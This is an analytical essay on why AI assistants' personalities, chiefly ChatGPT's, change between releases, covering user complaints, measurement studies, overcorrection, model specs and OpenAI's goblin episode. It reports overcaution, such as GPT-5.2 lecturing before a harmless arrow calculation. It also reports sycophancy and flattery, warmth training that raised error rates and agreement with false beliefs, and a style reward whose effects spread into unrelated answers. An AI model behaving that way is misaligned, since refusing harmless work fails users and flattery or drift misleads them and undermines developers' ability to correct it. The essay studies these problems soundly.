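| 7 Oct 2026 | GPT-6: mixes text, visuals and interactive elements | To fit the format to the question; none for tone |

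Boredom is not among these reasons. That is weak evidence that it played no part, because a company may not know why its users want a change, and "more natural" could describe almost any change.

The timing is stronger evidence against boredom as the cause of the changes. Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI announced a dozen updates that involved tone or style, and the longest gap between them was about seven weeks, so most users had little time to tire of any one version.

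Users also complained soon after releases. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* mentions complaints that GPT-5 felt cold and clinical, and OpenAI made it warmer the same month it launched. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that some users were complaining about GPT-5.2's tone little more than a week after its release. People can't have grown tired of a manner that quickly unless they had already met it in an earlier version.

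OpenAI first responded to those complaints by letting users adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emojis and formatting. It changed the default a month later. The controls evidently didn't satisfy everyone, since Data Phoenix mentions reports that some people cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-5.2's tone.

Boredom is most plausible as a reason for cutting back small habits that lasted across versions. On its launch page for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI showed a sample poem about a retiring postman that ended with a mailbox emoji. Nine weeks later, it promised fewer "gratuitous emojis". Sample answers from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 also ended by offering to say more "if you want", and OpenAI set out to reduce that phrase 13 days after the launch. People tire fastest of things they can easily count, so repetition may have made these habits irritating, though some users probably disliked them from the start.

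### What measurements show

Findeis and colleagues gave the same 500 prompts to several releases of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their AI judge compared each answer with GPT-4o's on the standard 40 traits, so a positive strength score here means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o did.

| Model | Friendlier tone | More verbose | More bold and italics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
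| GPT-5.1 | −0.18 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.14 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

The researchers measured how much each family changed by taking the difference between its highest and lowest score on each trait and averaging over all 40 traits. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT's personality moved about twice as much, even though its three models were released closer together than those of the other families.

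Chance accounts for only a small part of these figures. The margins of error on individual scores are mostly 0.05 or less. With a margin of 0.05, the highest and lowest scores from three tests of one unchanged model would differ by about 0.04.

The averages are a poor measure of changes in warmth, however. ChatGPT's four largest changes were in bold text, verbosity, structure and concision. Without those four traits, the averages would be about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. Gemini's friendliness changed more than ChatGPT's, by 0.57 compared with 0.44.

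Claude's changes look more like a trend on several traits. From one version to the next, its answers became more structured, casual, confident and creative. But the last of the four models belongs to a different line, Opus, which may explain part of the final change. The researchers tested only one version of Grok, xAI's assistant, so we can't tell from their data whether its personality has changed.

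ChatGPT and Gemini both show a reversal, with one unusually plain model between two fuller ones in each family. Of the 30 traits on which ChatGPT changed most, 28 moved one way between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and then at least slightly back in GPT-5.3. For Gemini, 25 of 30 traits reversed. The traits are connected, so these aren't dozens of separate reversals. GPT-5.1 gave a shorter answer than GPT-4o in more than 92% of the pairs that differed in length, and a short answer has less room for examples, compliments and emojis.

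The AI judge's scores also contradict the accounts of users and OpenAI, which suggest that ChatGPT became cooler and then warmer. Users called GPT-5 cold, but it scored as friendlier than GPT-4o. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational", but it scored as less friendly than GPT-5.

Several things could explain this mismatch. The comparison used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which OpenAI later updated several times. The researchers accessed the models through an outside service, probably without ChatGPT's system prompt. Their prompts were general questions, whereas the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth often used it for company. A model could easily become warmer in conversations about grief while becoming plainer in answers about spreadsheets.

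The clearest industry-wide movement up to 2025 was a trend rather than a cycle. Kirk and colleagues measured a rise in relationship-building of 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of 0.26 points. The average can't keep rising at that rate for more than a few years, because the scale stops at 10.

The trend adds only about a quarter of a point every three months, so a model a full point warmer or cooler than its predecessor would stand out. But the trend is a line fitted through all the companies' models together, which smooths out such swings. The trend may also have ended since. GPT-5.3 scored lower on friendliness than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although friendliness isn't quite what Kirk and colleagues measured.

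### How small a change can a test detect?

An assistant gives different answers when asked the same question twice, so two tests of an unchanged model won't match exactly. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) developed a test that accounts for this variation. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

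Kaplan's method begins with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model and should find no difference. The next step is to train a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create changes of known strength. When the method finds no change in another case, it also gives the size of the change it could have missed. With 30 questions on each of two dispositions, each question in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests, it could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

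If someone asks two releases 200 questions each and about half of the answers are warm, the margin of error on the difference between the releases is about 10 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 57% could therefore easily be chance. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

Kaplan reviewed earlier studies of changes in released models and found that none had stated the smallest change it could detect:

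- Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their March 2023 and June 2023 versions, and the results differed widely on several tasks. They came closest to a null test, because they also checked how often the same version disagreed with itself (2.8% and 7.0%).
- A project called ChatLog tracked ChatGPT's answers over time.
- Naser traced changes in moral values across editions of 14 models.
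- Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

The last result suggests that a list of announced updates can miss important changes, but without a null test it's hard to know how much of the difference was due to chance.

Kaplan's experiments measured safety, not tone, and used two small open models, but two findings would also matter for personality. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven dispositions didn't change, although some individual dispositions did. An average over 40 traits could hide a large change in warmth in the same way. Kaplan also found that with reasoning switched off, a model's answers changed steadily as the share of harmful training examples grew, but when the same model reasoned before answering, its answers barely changed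 until that share reached 90%. A fair comparison of two releases should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both. That isn't always possible with ChatGPT, because GPT-5.1 Instant began to reason briefly before answering harder questions.

### Lawsuits, accidents and competition

Legal and safety pressure could explain why ChatGPT became more cautious and then less so. *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1’s eight new personalities* describes opposite complaints that OpenAI faced. Some people found its earlier models too cheerful and flattering, while others objected to how it changed GPT-5's default style after several lawsuits over suicides.

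In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to notice signs of distress and calm the conversation. GPT-5.2 later reassured people who might not have been upset. When a user asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", it began by telling them they weren't broken. The distress training may have affected ordinary conversations too, but this is only a guess based on the timing and wording. GPT-5.3 dropped that opening line but, when asked the same question, still told the user that this wasn't a personal failure.

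GPT-5.2 was also cautious about harmless requests. When asked to calculate the path of an arrow over a very long distance, it first explained at length what it couldn't help with. GPT-5.3 asked for the details and began the calculation.

This kind of pressure could produce a real cycle. A tragedy would make the developer more cautious, users would find the cautious model preachy, the developer would relax it, and another tragedy would start the process again. The developer would become more cautious after an incident, regardless of how long users had had the current version. This explanation fits the changes of October 2025 and March 2026 better than boredom does, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.1 warmer.

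Accidents can also change a personality, as the spread of the word "goblin" showed. In August 2026, ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions while chatting with a journalist about a Netflix series. The journalist had said nothing stronger than "God damn", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, and colleagues and Reddit users had also noticed ChatGPT swearing unexpectedly.

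In *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, a Russian summary of the journalist's findings, Вильтовский suggests that the swearing may have come from OpenAI's update to its Model Spec that week. The Spec treats avoiding profanity as a default that context can override. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to talk like a pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. But one Reddit user reported that ChatGPT swore even though they had never sworn at it. The Spec also only describes what OpenAI wants, and editing it doesn't retrain the model. The new versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI had introduced about two weeks earlier seem a likelier cause.

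The swearing may have been a side effect of making ChatGPT more conversational. It could also be part of a wider change. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes a report's author: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." This suggests that the swearing is a by-product of training, since users didn't ask for it, but getting stuck doesn't explain why a model would swear about a television character.

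An accident followed by a repair can look like a cycle. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on some settings and, by mistake, on the "Extended" setting too. It restored the "Extended" setting on 4 February. A plot of the model's reasoning length would have shown a fall and then a return without any change in users' tastes.

Competition might explain the frequency of releases, and perhaps some of their tone. GPT-5.1 followed an internal memo about unprecedented competition and a safer model that wasn't connecting with users. Shortly before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI declared a "code red" as Google gained ground. But an executive told VentureBeat that this was "not the reason it's coming out this week", and the head of post-training said the company had settled on that week many months before.

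If companies copy each other's successful manners, their assistants should become more alike. That has happened with compliments. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55 for complimenting the user's question, GPT-5 scored 0.20 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored −0.07. The newest models tested from the three families all scored between −0.01 and 0.03. But the companies might have cut back on compliments independently, after seeing how people reacted to the flattering version of GPT-4o.

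There's little sign so far that flattery is returning. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, found Reddit users divided over whether ChatGPT still flatters people, though newer versions seemed less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o. The developers appear to have treated flattery as a mistake and mostly kept their correction in place.

### Overcorrection

A developer that tries to fix a personality may change it too much. Suppose that users want a fixed level of warmth, and that the assistant's error is how far it is above or below that level. If each release corrects k times the current error, then

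new error = old error − k × old error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 1.5, each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction. A personality that starts 4 points too warm becomes 2 points too cool, then 1 point too warm, then half a point too cool. These reversals happen even though users never get bored or want anything new.

| Correction (k) | Start | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Result |
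|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Approaches the target from one side |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reaches it at once |
| 1.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | Shrinking swings |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | Permanent cycle |
| 2.5 | 4 | −6 | 9 | −13.5 | Growing swings |

A company could overcorrect if several teams address the same problem separately. If three teams each make a change that removes half of the excess warmth, together they remove 1.5 times the excess. OpenAI's flattering update also combined several changes that had each looked good individually. Complaints can also make an error seem larger than it is, because users who are content with a model's tone rarely write in to say so.

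A delay can cause a cycle even when each correction is exactly the right size. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, so much of the work on it was probably complete before OpenAI had learned how users felt about GPT-5.1. Suppose that every release corrects the error of the version before the current one:

new error = current error − previous error

If the first two versions are both 4 points too warm, the errors run 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 and then repeat. The third version is right, but the developer is still responding to complaints about the second, so it makes the fourth too cool. If the developer corrects only half of the old error each time, the errors run 4, 4, 2, 0, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, and the swings fade. A company that updates its assistant every month may therefore do better by making smaller changes. OpenAI sometimes does this. Sam Altman called the February 2026 update "Not a huge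 change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

Lasting swings could come from overcorrection rather than boredom. In the simplest version of the model, overcorrection between 1 and 2 produces swings that die out. But each new AI model brings new errors, and if training adds or removes a few points of warmth at random, an overcorrecting developer will keep swinging back and forth around the target.

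ChatGPT's friendliness scores of 0.26, −0.18 and 0.14 fit this model exactly, with a correction of about 1.7 and a target close to 0, which is GPT-4o's level of friendliness. This fit isn't evidence for overcorrection, because the model can fit any three scores that rise and fall by different amounts. Testing the model requires a fourth score. On these assumptions, the next default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, should score about −0.09 on the same prompts.

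When a developer overcorrects, the assistant's warmth moves around the level most popular with users, which stays the same. When users get bored, the most popular level shifts away from what they have been using. A developer could tell these apart by asking new and long-standing users to choose among several levels of warmth. Both groups would choose the same level if the developer were only overcorrecting, but bored long-standing users would choose a level further from the current default than new users would.

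### What six alternating changes would prove

Someone looking for a cycle could find one in ChatGPT's record, where six changes in a row alternate between cooler and warmer. GPT-5 seemed cold, GPT-5.1 was supposed to be warmer, and some users found GPT-5.2 rude. The January update then made it more conversational, the February update made it more measured, and GPT-5.3 was friendlier than GPT-5.1 in the tests.

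Six changes, each toward a warmer or cooler model, can occur in 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences. Two of them alternate perfectly, one starting with a cooler model and the other with a warmer one. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the probability of perfect alternation would be 2 in 64, or about 3%, which would often count as statistically significant.

But this sequence depends on several convenient choices. It requires counting the two warmer updates of August and November 2025 as one change, and treating GPT-5.2 as cooler although OpenAI said it had kept GPT-5.1's tone. It also relies on OpenAI's description for GPT-5.1, which conflicts with the AI judge's results, but on the AI judge's scores for GPT-5.3.

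Someone could also have picked a different trait after looking at the record. The announcements about length and formatting, for instance, show a trend and not a cycle. From May to August 2026, OpenAI repeatedly promised tighter, less cluttered or more focused answers. Each extra trait is another chance to find a pattern:

| Independent traits checked | Chance that at least one alternates perfectly over six changes |
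|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 40 | 72% |

Real traits overlap, so checking 40 of them gives fewer than 40 independent chances. Still, a perfect alternation on some trait wouldn't be surprising.

Coin flips are also too strict a comparison. If a developer aims for the same warmth every time but misses at random, independently each time, an unusually warm release will usually be followed by a cooler one, because most releases are cooler than an unusually warm one. Of any three releases in a row, the second will be the warmest or the coolest two thirds of the time. Of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven releases, 544 alternate perfectly between warmer and cooler, a probability of about 1 in 9. Random misses can therefore look like a cycle without any boredom or overcorrection.

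Convincing evidence of a pattern would require a much longer record. In a search through 40 traits, the chance of finding a perfect alternation by luck would fall below 5% only after 11 changes under the coin-flip assumption, or 16 if the developer is missing a fixed target at random. A real cycle might also take several releases to turn, which would require an even longer record.

A quicker test would be to choose one trait now, fix the prompts and scoring, and predict the direction of each change before the new model comes out. Random guessing would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting six such predictions right. Six correct predictions would show that the changes were predictable, but researchers would still need ratings from new and long-standing users to find out whether boredom caused them.

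## Can an assistant's manner change while its character stays the same?

Changes in tone may be harmless. A doctor can be chatty one year and brisk the next and still make the same diagnoses. On this view, a developer can let an assistant's manner follow users' tastes, even if those tastes move in cycles, as long as the assistant's honesty and values stay fixed. The developer would have to decide which traits are manner and which are character, and then find a way to train the manner without changing the character.

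### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise to keep fixed

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its assistant to have. The company compares Claude to an actor, who can play many parts without becoming a different person. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting, or take on another voice when someone has a legitimate reason to ask for one, but its values and personality should stay the same. One of those values is honesty, so it shouldn't tell even white lies. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to, which seems to rule out changing its personality just to hold their attention.

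Anthropic therefore treats personality, like values, as something that should stay fixed. It hopes Claude will have traits such as warmth, curiosity and directness. A company that followed this document closely couldn't treat a loss of warmth as just a change of style, even if most users had tired of warmth.

OpenAI draws the line elsewhere, between tone and truthfulness. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) puts tone at "guideline", the lowest of five levels of authority. Truthfulness and objectivity are one level up, where only an explicit instruction can override them. In March 2026, OpenAI said that these two "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". It had also promised that personalisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level.

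These levels limit what a user can change during a conversation, but not what OpenAI's training changes between releases. If a reward model learns that people prefer confident answers, the next version may express uncertainty less often, even though nobody explicitly told it to. OpenAI has made some promises about training, including that it won't optimise responses for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. It treats a mismatch between a model and the Spec as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either one.

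An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Be approachable", which OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* summarises as a default style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in October 2026 and let style adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. Users can ask the model to argue for one side, but it shouldn't take a side based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

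| Document | Tone and warmth | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's Constitution, January 2026 | Tone adapts, but personality stays constant | No lies, including white lies |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | A default that hints can change | A default that only explicit instructions can change |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Most detailed rules retired; style follows people's preferences | One of five core values |

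The revision lets the model accommodate users' tastes more, but mostly for one user at a time. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes new memory rules under which the model shouldn't turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user wants that. A bored user could ask for pirate jokes on Tuesday and get the usual manner back on Wednesday. If the model follows these rules well, fewer people should need the default to change.

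But the revision also makes a drifting default harder to criticise. In March, OpenAI had argued that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. When the Spec described a warm default, anyone could point out that a cold new model didn't match it. Now a default that shifts from warm to dry over five releases may not break any written rule.

People also disagree about what counts as style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had cut back sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious" as part of removing style guidance. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he wrote. OpenAI's own ranking supports his point, since it had placed both sections at the same level as truthfulness and above the section on tone. OpenAI could reply that care for people is now one of the five core values.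 Still, the case shows that a company can move a trait from character to style by editing a document, before any user has asked for a change.

Developers have little independent advice on where to draw this line. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that companies around the world now publish model specs but have few outside guides to writing them. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked members of the public where they disagree with the new balance.

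OpenAI has also said that it wants the manner itself to be fairly steady. In March 2026 it was aiming for a "familiar and stable experience", which would protect users from a cycle, whatever caused it. But it didn't define how much change would be too much, and it announced several more changes of tone or formatting in the following months.

### Training for warmth can reduce accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether training can change manner alone. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

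Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points on average across the tasks, and the paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The average increase was about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a false belief the user had stated, such as a wrong answer to their own question.

The models hadn't learned the new errors from the training data, so the warm manner itself seems to have caused them. One possible reason is that people who are being kind often soften the truth, so a model trained on human writing may have learned to associate the two. Another possibility was that any extra training would have damaged the models. To check, the researchers used the same method to train some of them to be colder, and those models were generally about as accurate as the originals or more accurate.

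The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer relying on those tests would have concluded that only the tone had changed, but questions from sad or mistaken users would have revealed the difference.

If an assistant's warmth rises and falls from version to version, its reliability could change too. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of a set of questions wrong when its manner is neutral and 17% when it is warm. If the developer alternates between the two manners, the error rate will alternate between 10% and 17%. Users would notice the change in tone straight away, but few would check enough answers to notice the change in accuracy.

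The link isn't fixed, though. In the three-week trial of GPT-4o, one version affirmed users' views and another challenged them, even though both had the same instructions about tone. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it reported no increase in sycophancy in its internal tests. It called the change subtle, whereas Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained their models to be much warmer and did nothing to protect accuracy. To protect accuracy, a company can add rewards for correct answers, as OpenAI does.

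In the UK trial, by contrast, the warmer versions were also more sycophantic. These results suggest that making an assistant warmer also makes it flatter users more and make more errors unless the developer works to prevent this, and that developers need to test for both problems each time they change the tone.

An assistant can also become less overbearing and more accurate at the same time. OpenAI meant GPT-5.3 Instant to be less preachy than its predecessor, and the new model also made up facts less often. On questions about subjects like medicine, law and finance, the rate fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it couldn't. On conversations in which users had reported factual mistakes, it fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. OpenAI changed many things in that release, so the new tone may not have contributed to the improvement.

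### Training on one thing can shift another

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied accidental changes of this kind. They looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make up facts. Their method was much like the one Lu and colleagues used to find the Assistant Axis, except that it compared a model's answers when told to show a trait with its answers when told to avoid it.

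The researchers then trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on collections of text. Some collections were designed to display one of the three traits. Others had narrower faults, such as wrong answers to maths problems or bad medical advice. Several of these also changed seemingly unrelated traits. For example, training on faulty maths could make a model more sycophantic or malicious.

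The further a model moved along a trait's direction during training, the more strongly it tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A developer could therefore measure the shift inside the model as well as read its answers. The researchers could also estimate before training which texts were likely to cause a shift, and leave them out.

They also tested a stranger remedy, which was to add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. If the added direction already pushed the model towards sycophancy, for example, training put less pressure on the model to become sycophantic itself. This limited the unwanted change and did little damage to the models' general ability.

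These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than leading assistants, and many of the texts were deliberately bad. They show that traits can shift by accident, but not how often a normal change of tone causes this. They also partly support the reassuring view, because a developer that knows which traits it wants to protect can watch for changes in them and correct those changes. But the developer has to choose the traits in advance, and nobody had thought to watch for goblins in ChatGPT's responses.

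### How the goblins got out

OpenAI's goblin problem began with the reward for ChatGPT's optional Nerdy style, though the people who designed that reward had no particular interest in goblins. The style's system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who loved science, found the world strange and used playful language to avoid pomposity.

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase didn't seem alarming, since a single metaphor about a goblin can be charming.

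Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared different groups of users. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as any other response. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly. The remaining third came from conversations in which nobody had chosen the Nerdy style.

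OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare, for the same training tasks, answers that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't, and found that the Nerdy reward favoured those that did. This explained why goblins appeared in the Nerdy personality's answers, but not why they appeared elsewhere.

To explain the rest, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100 under Nerdy, it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 without it. The model received the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but what it learned also affected its answers without the prompt.

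Reusing model-written answers as training examples probably strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the optional Nerdy style in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy style, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which showed that the style still influenced the default after it was retired. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to keep goblins out.

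This is strong evidence that developers can't assume a reward for one style will affect only that style, because OpenAI measured the spread during training and identified the reward that caused it. It is weaker evidence about character, because what spread was a mannerism, and OpenAI didn't report that the model became less honest or less careful.

The case is still worrying because OpenAI took about four months to get from the first word count to the cause, even though "goblin" is easy to count and users and employees could all recognise it. If the reward for a playful style had instead made the model slightly more willing to agree with people, no single answer would have looked strange, and there would have been no word to search for.

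### Can a menu of styles satisfy people who want a change?

Users who want a change can choose one of ChatGPT's optional styles or adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis, while the default stays the same.

The Nerdy case shows that training a model to perform one style can change its other styles, because they all come from the same model. Offering the menu of styles through prompts alone would avoid that risk, but the model might perform them less well.

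It's also unclear how many people use such menus. The best figure is Nerdy's 2.5% of responses. If seven optional styles were each that popular, the default would still produce 82.5% of responses. Nerdy's share is of responses, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. We also can't tell from it whether Nerdy's users were bored with the default or had disliked it from the start.

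In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people much finer controls. Each participant had three conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, one about handling stress, one about making sense of a nightmare and one about leading a difficult team. Eight sliders, each running from 1 to 5, controlled traits such as engagement, vibrancy and subservience. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could adjust one slider after each of its six turns.

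Participants adjusted the personality to suit the task. In the stress conversation, 63% tended to explore, often turning traits up gradually. In the nightmare conversation, 63% moved sliders back and forth in response to the chatbot's replies. In the leadership task, the largest group (48%) mostly kept their settings. But participants wanted some things in every task, above all a helpful chatbot. They changed engagement and decency least, and neuroticism, subservience and instability most.

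This looks more like a search for a suitable manner than a wish for novelty. Someone who wants a calm assistant for a nightmare and a brisk one for a team meeting can keep both preferences for years. However, the study took about an hour per person, which is too short for anyone to tire of a personality. The interface also encouraged people to experiment, so their behaviour can't show how often they would use the sliders at home.

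Participants gave the chatbot an average trust score of 3.85, higher than the 3.57 they had given AI in general. The sliders may have increased trust, but no group used the same chatbot without them, and people may trust a chatbot that has just been useful to them more than they trust "AI". Some participants suggested ready-made personalities, which would bring back something like ChatGPT's menu.

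The sliders also mixed manner with character. Vibrancy is mostly tone, but a more subservient assistant may be less willing to tell users they are wrong. If users can turn up subservience because they are bored, their taste for novelty can change traits that the developer meant to protect. A safer menu would offer only traits that tests have shown don't affect accuracy or honesty.

Even a style that someone has chosen may not last. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used system prompts to make three models sarcastic or cold. An AI model wrote the user messages for 100 conversations of 100 turns each, about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. The researchers sent the same messages to each model in its sarcastic, cold and default styles, producing 90,000 replies. Another AI model rated each reply on seven-point scales, guided by examples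 that people had rated.

The table gives each style's average distance from the same model's default. For the sarcastic style, the average combines harm, negative emotion and inappropriate language. For the cold style, it combines empathy and how human the model seemed.

| Model and style | Distance early in the conversation | Distance late | Share of the difference lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
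| GPT-4o-mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

With two of the models, a user who chose sarcasm as a break from the default would therefore have lost more than half of the difference by late in a long conversation. This isn't inevitable, because Gemini hardly softened at all. But Gemini also played a deliberately harmful character in all 100 attempts, while the other two models' replies were blocked or safe every time. A model that holds firmly to any style it is given may be more dangerous when that style is harmful.

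The cold style lasted better, and it faded slightly less than its figures suggest. The ratings of DeepSeek's cold replies rose by 0.82 points over 100 turns on both scales, but the gap between them and the default replies shrank by 1.15. The rest of the change probably came from the default replies becoming less warm as the conversation went on.

The slide was faster in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment. In the sarcastic style, the distance fell by 1.55 points in the serious subjects and 0.67 in entertainment. Reani and colleagues are more concerned about the cold style, because someone may have good reasons to want medical facts without displays of sympathy, whereas few people would object if an assistant stopped being sarcastic to a patient.

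These were all older models, and the "users" followed a script regardless of how the model replied. A real person who had asked for sarcasm might joke back, which would help keep the sarcasm going, or complain when it faded. Starting a new conversation would also restore the chosen style, so the result matters most to people who keep one conversation open for weeks. A steered model like the one in the UK trial would hold its manner better than one that relies on a prompt.

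Users can also lose a style they chose from a menu. OpenAI retired Nerdy to fix a problem in everyone else's conversations, so the people who liked that style had to accept a change anyway.

### When users are right to want a change

An assistant whose character never changed would also keep its faults. Developers write the documents that describe an assistant's character under time pressure, about kinds of systems that didn't exist a few years ago, and Anthropic expects that parts of its constitution will look mistaken in retrospect. Users' complaints are one way to find the mistakes. If OpenAI had put stability first in April 2025, it would have kept a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

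GPT-5.2's long warning before the arrow calculation is a less dramatic example. Users called such answers preachy. They could have been bored with caution, but they also had a reason unrelated to taste. The question was harmless and the warning got in the way, which even a first-time ChatGPT user could see.

The difficulty is that a complaint about tone can be a correction, a fashion or both. Several kinds of evidence would help a developer to decide:

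| What to look at | If the complaint is a correction | If it is a fashion |
|---|---|---|
| New users' reactions | They object too | They mostly don't mind |
| Old and new replies, compared without labels | The new ones are also more accurate or useful | The new ones are only more appealing |
| Complaints months after the change | They stay low | Similar complaints begin about the new manner |
| The old manner after a long break | People still dislike it | People enjoy it again |

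None of these is enough alone. New users may not mind a goblin, but a word that turns up in every other answer is still a fault, one that people notice only with repeated use. The last row helps with this. If people who have had a year without goblins are glad to see them back at the same rate, they had probably just tired of them. If the goblins still annoy them, the developer was right to remove them. The decision hardly matters for a small verbal habit, because cutting it does no harm, but it matters much more when users want an assistant to stop expressing doubt or to disagree with them less.

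When users complain that an assistant is too timid, the developer has to check whether its doubts are justified, because users' preferences can't settle that. Voters on Chatbot Arena slightly disfavoured answers that admitted limits or uncertainty, but that would be a poor reason to stop admitting them. If an assistant is right 95% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, users who find it too timid have spotted a real error. If it is right 70% of the time, they want it to sound more certain than it should.

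The developer also needs to check that a change of manner hasn't changed anything else, and comparing each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and each change of tone adds 1 percentage point. With about 770 questions per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 3 points, so every update passes. After ten updates, the assistant gets 20% wrong. Detecting a 1-point increase would take about 7,000 questions per version, but comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline after about four updates, using the same 770 questions. The questions should include some from sad and mistaken users, because Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found the largest effects there.

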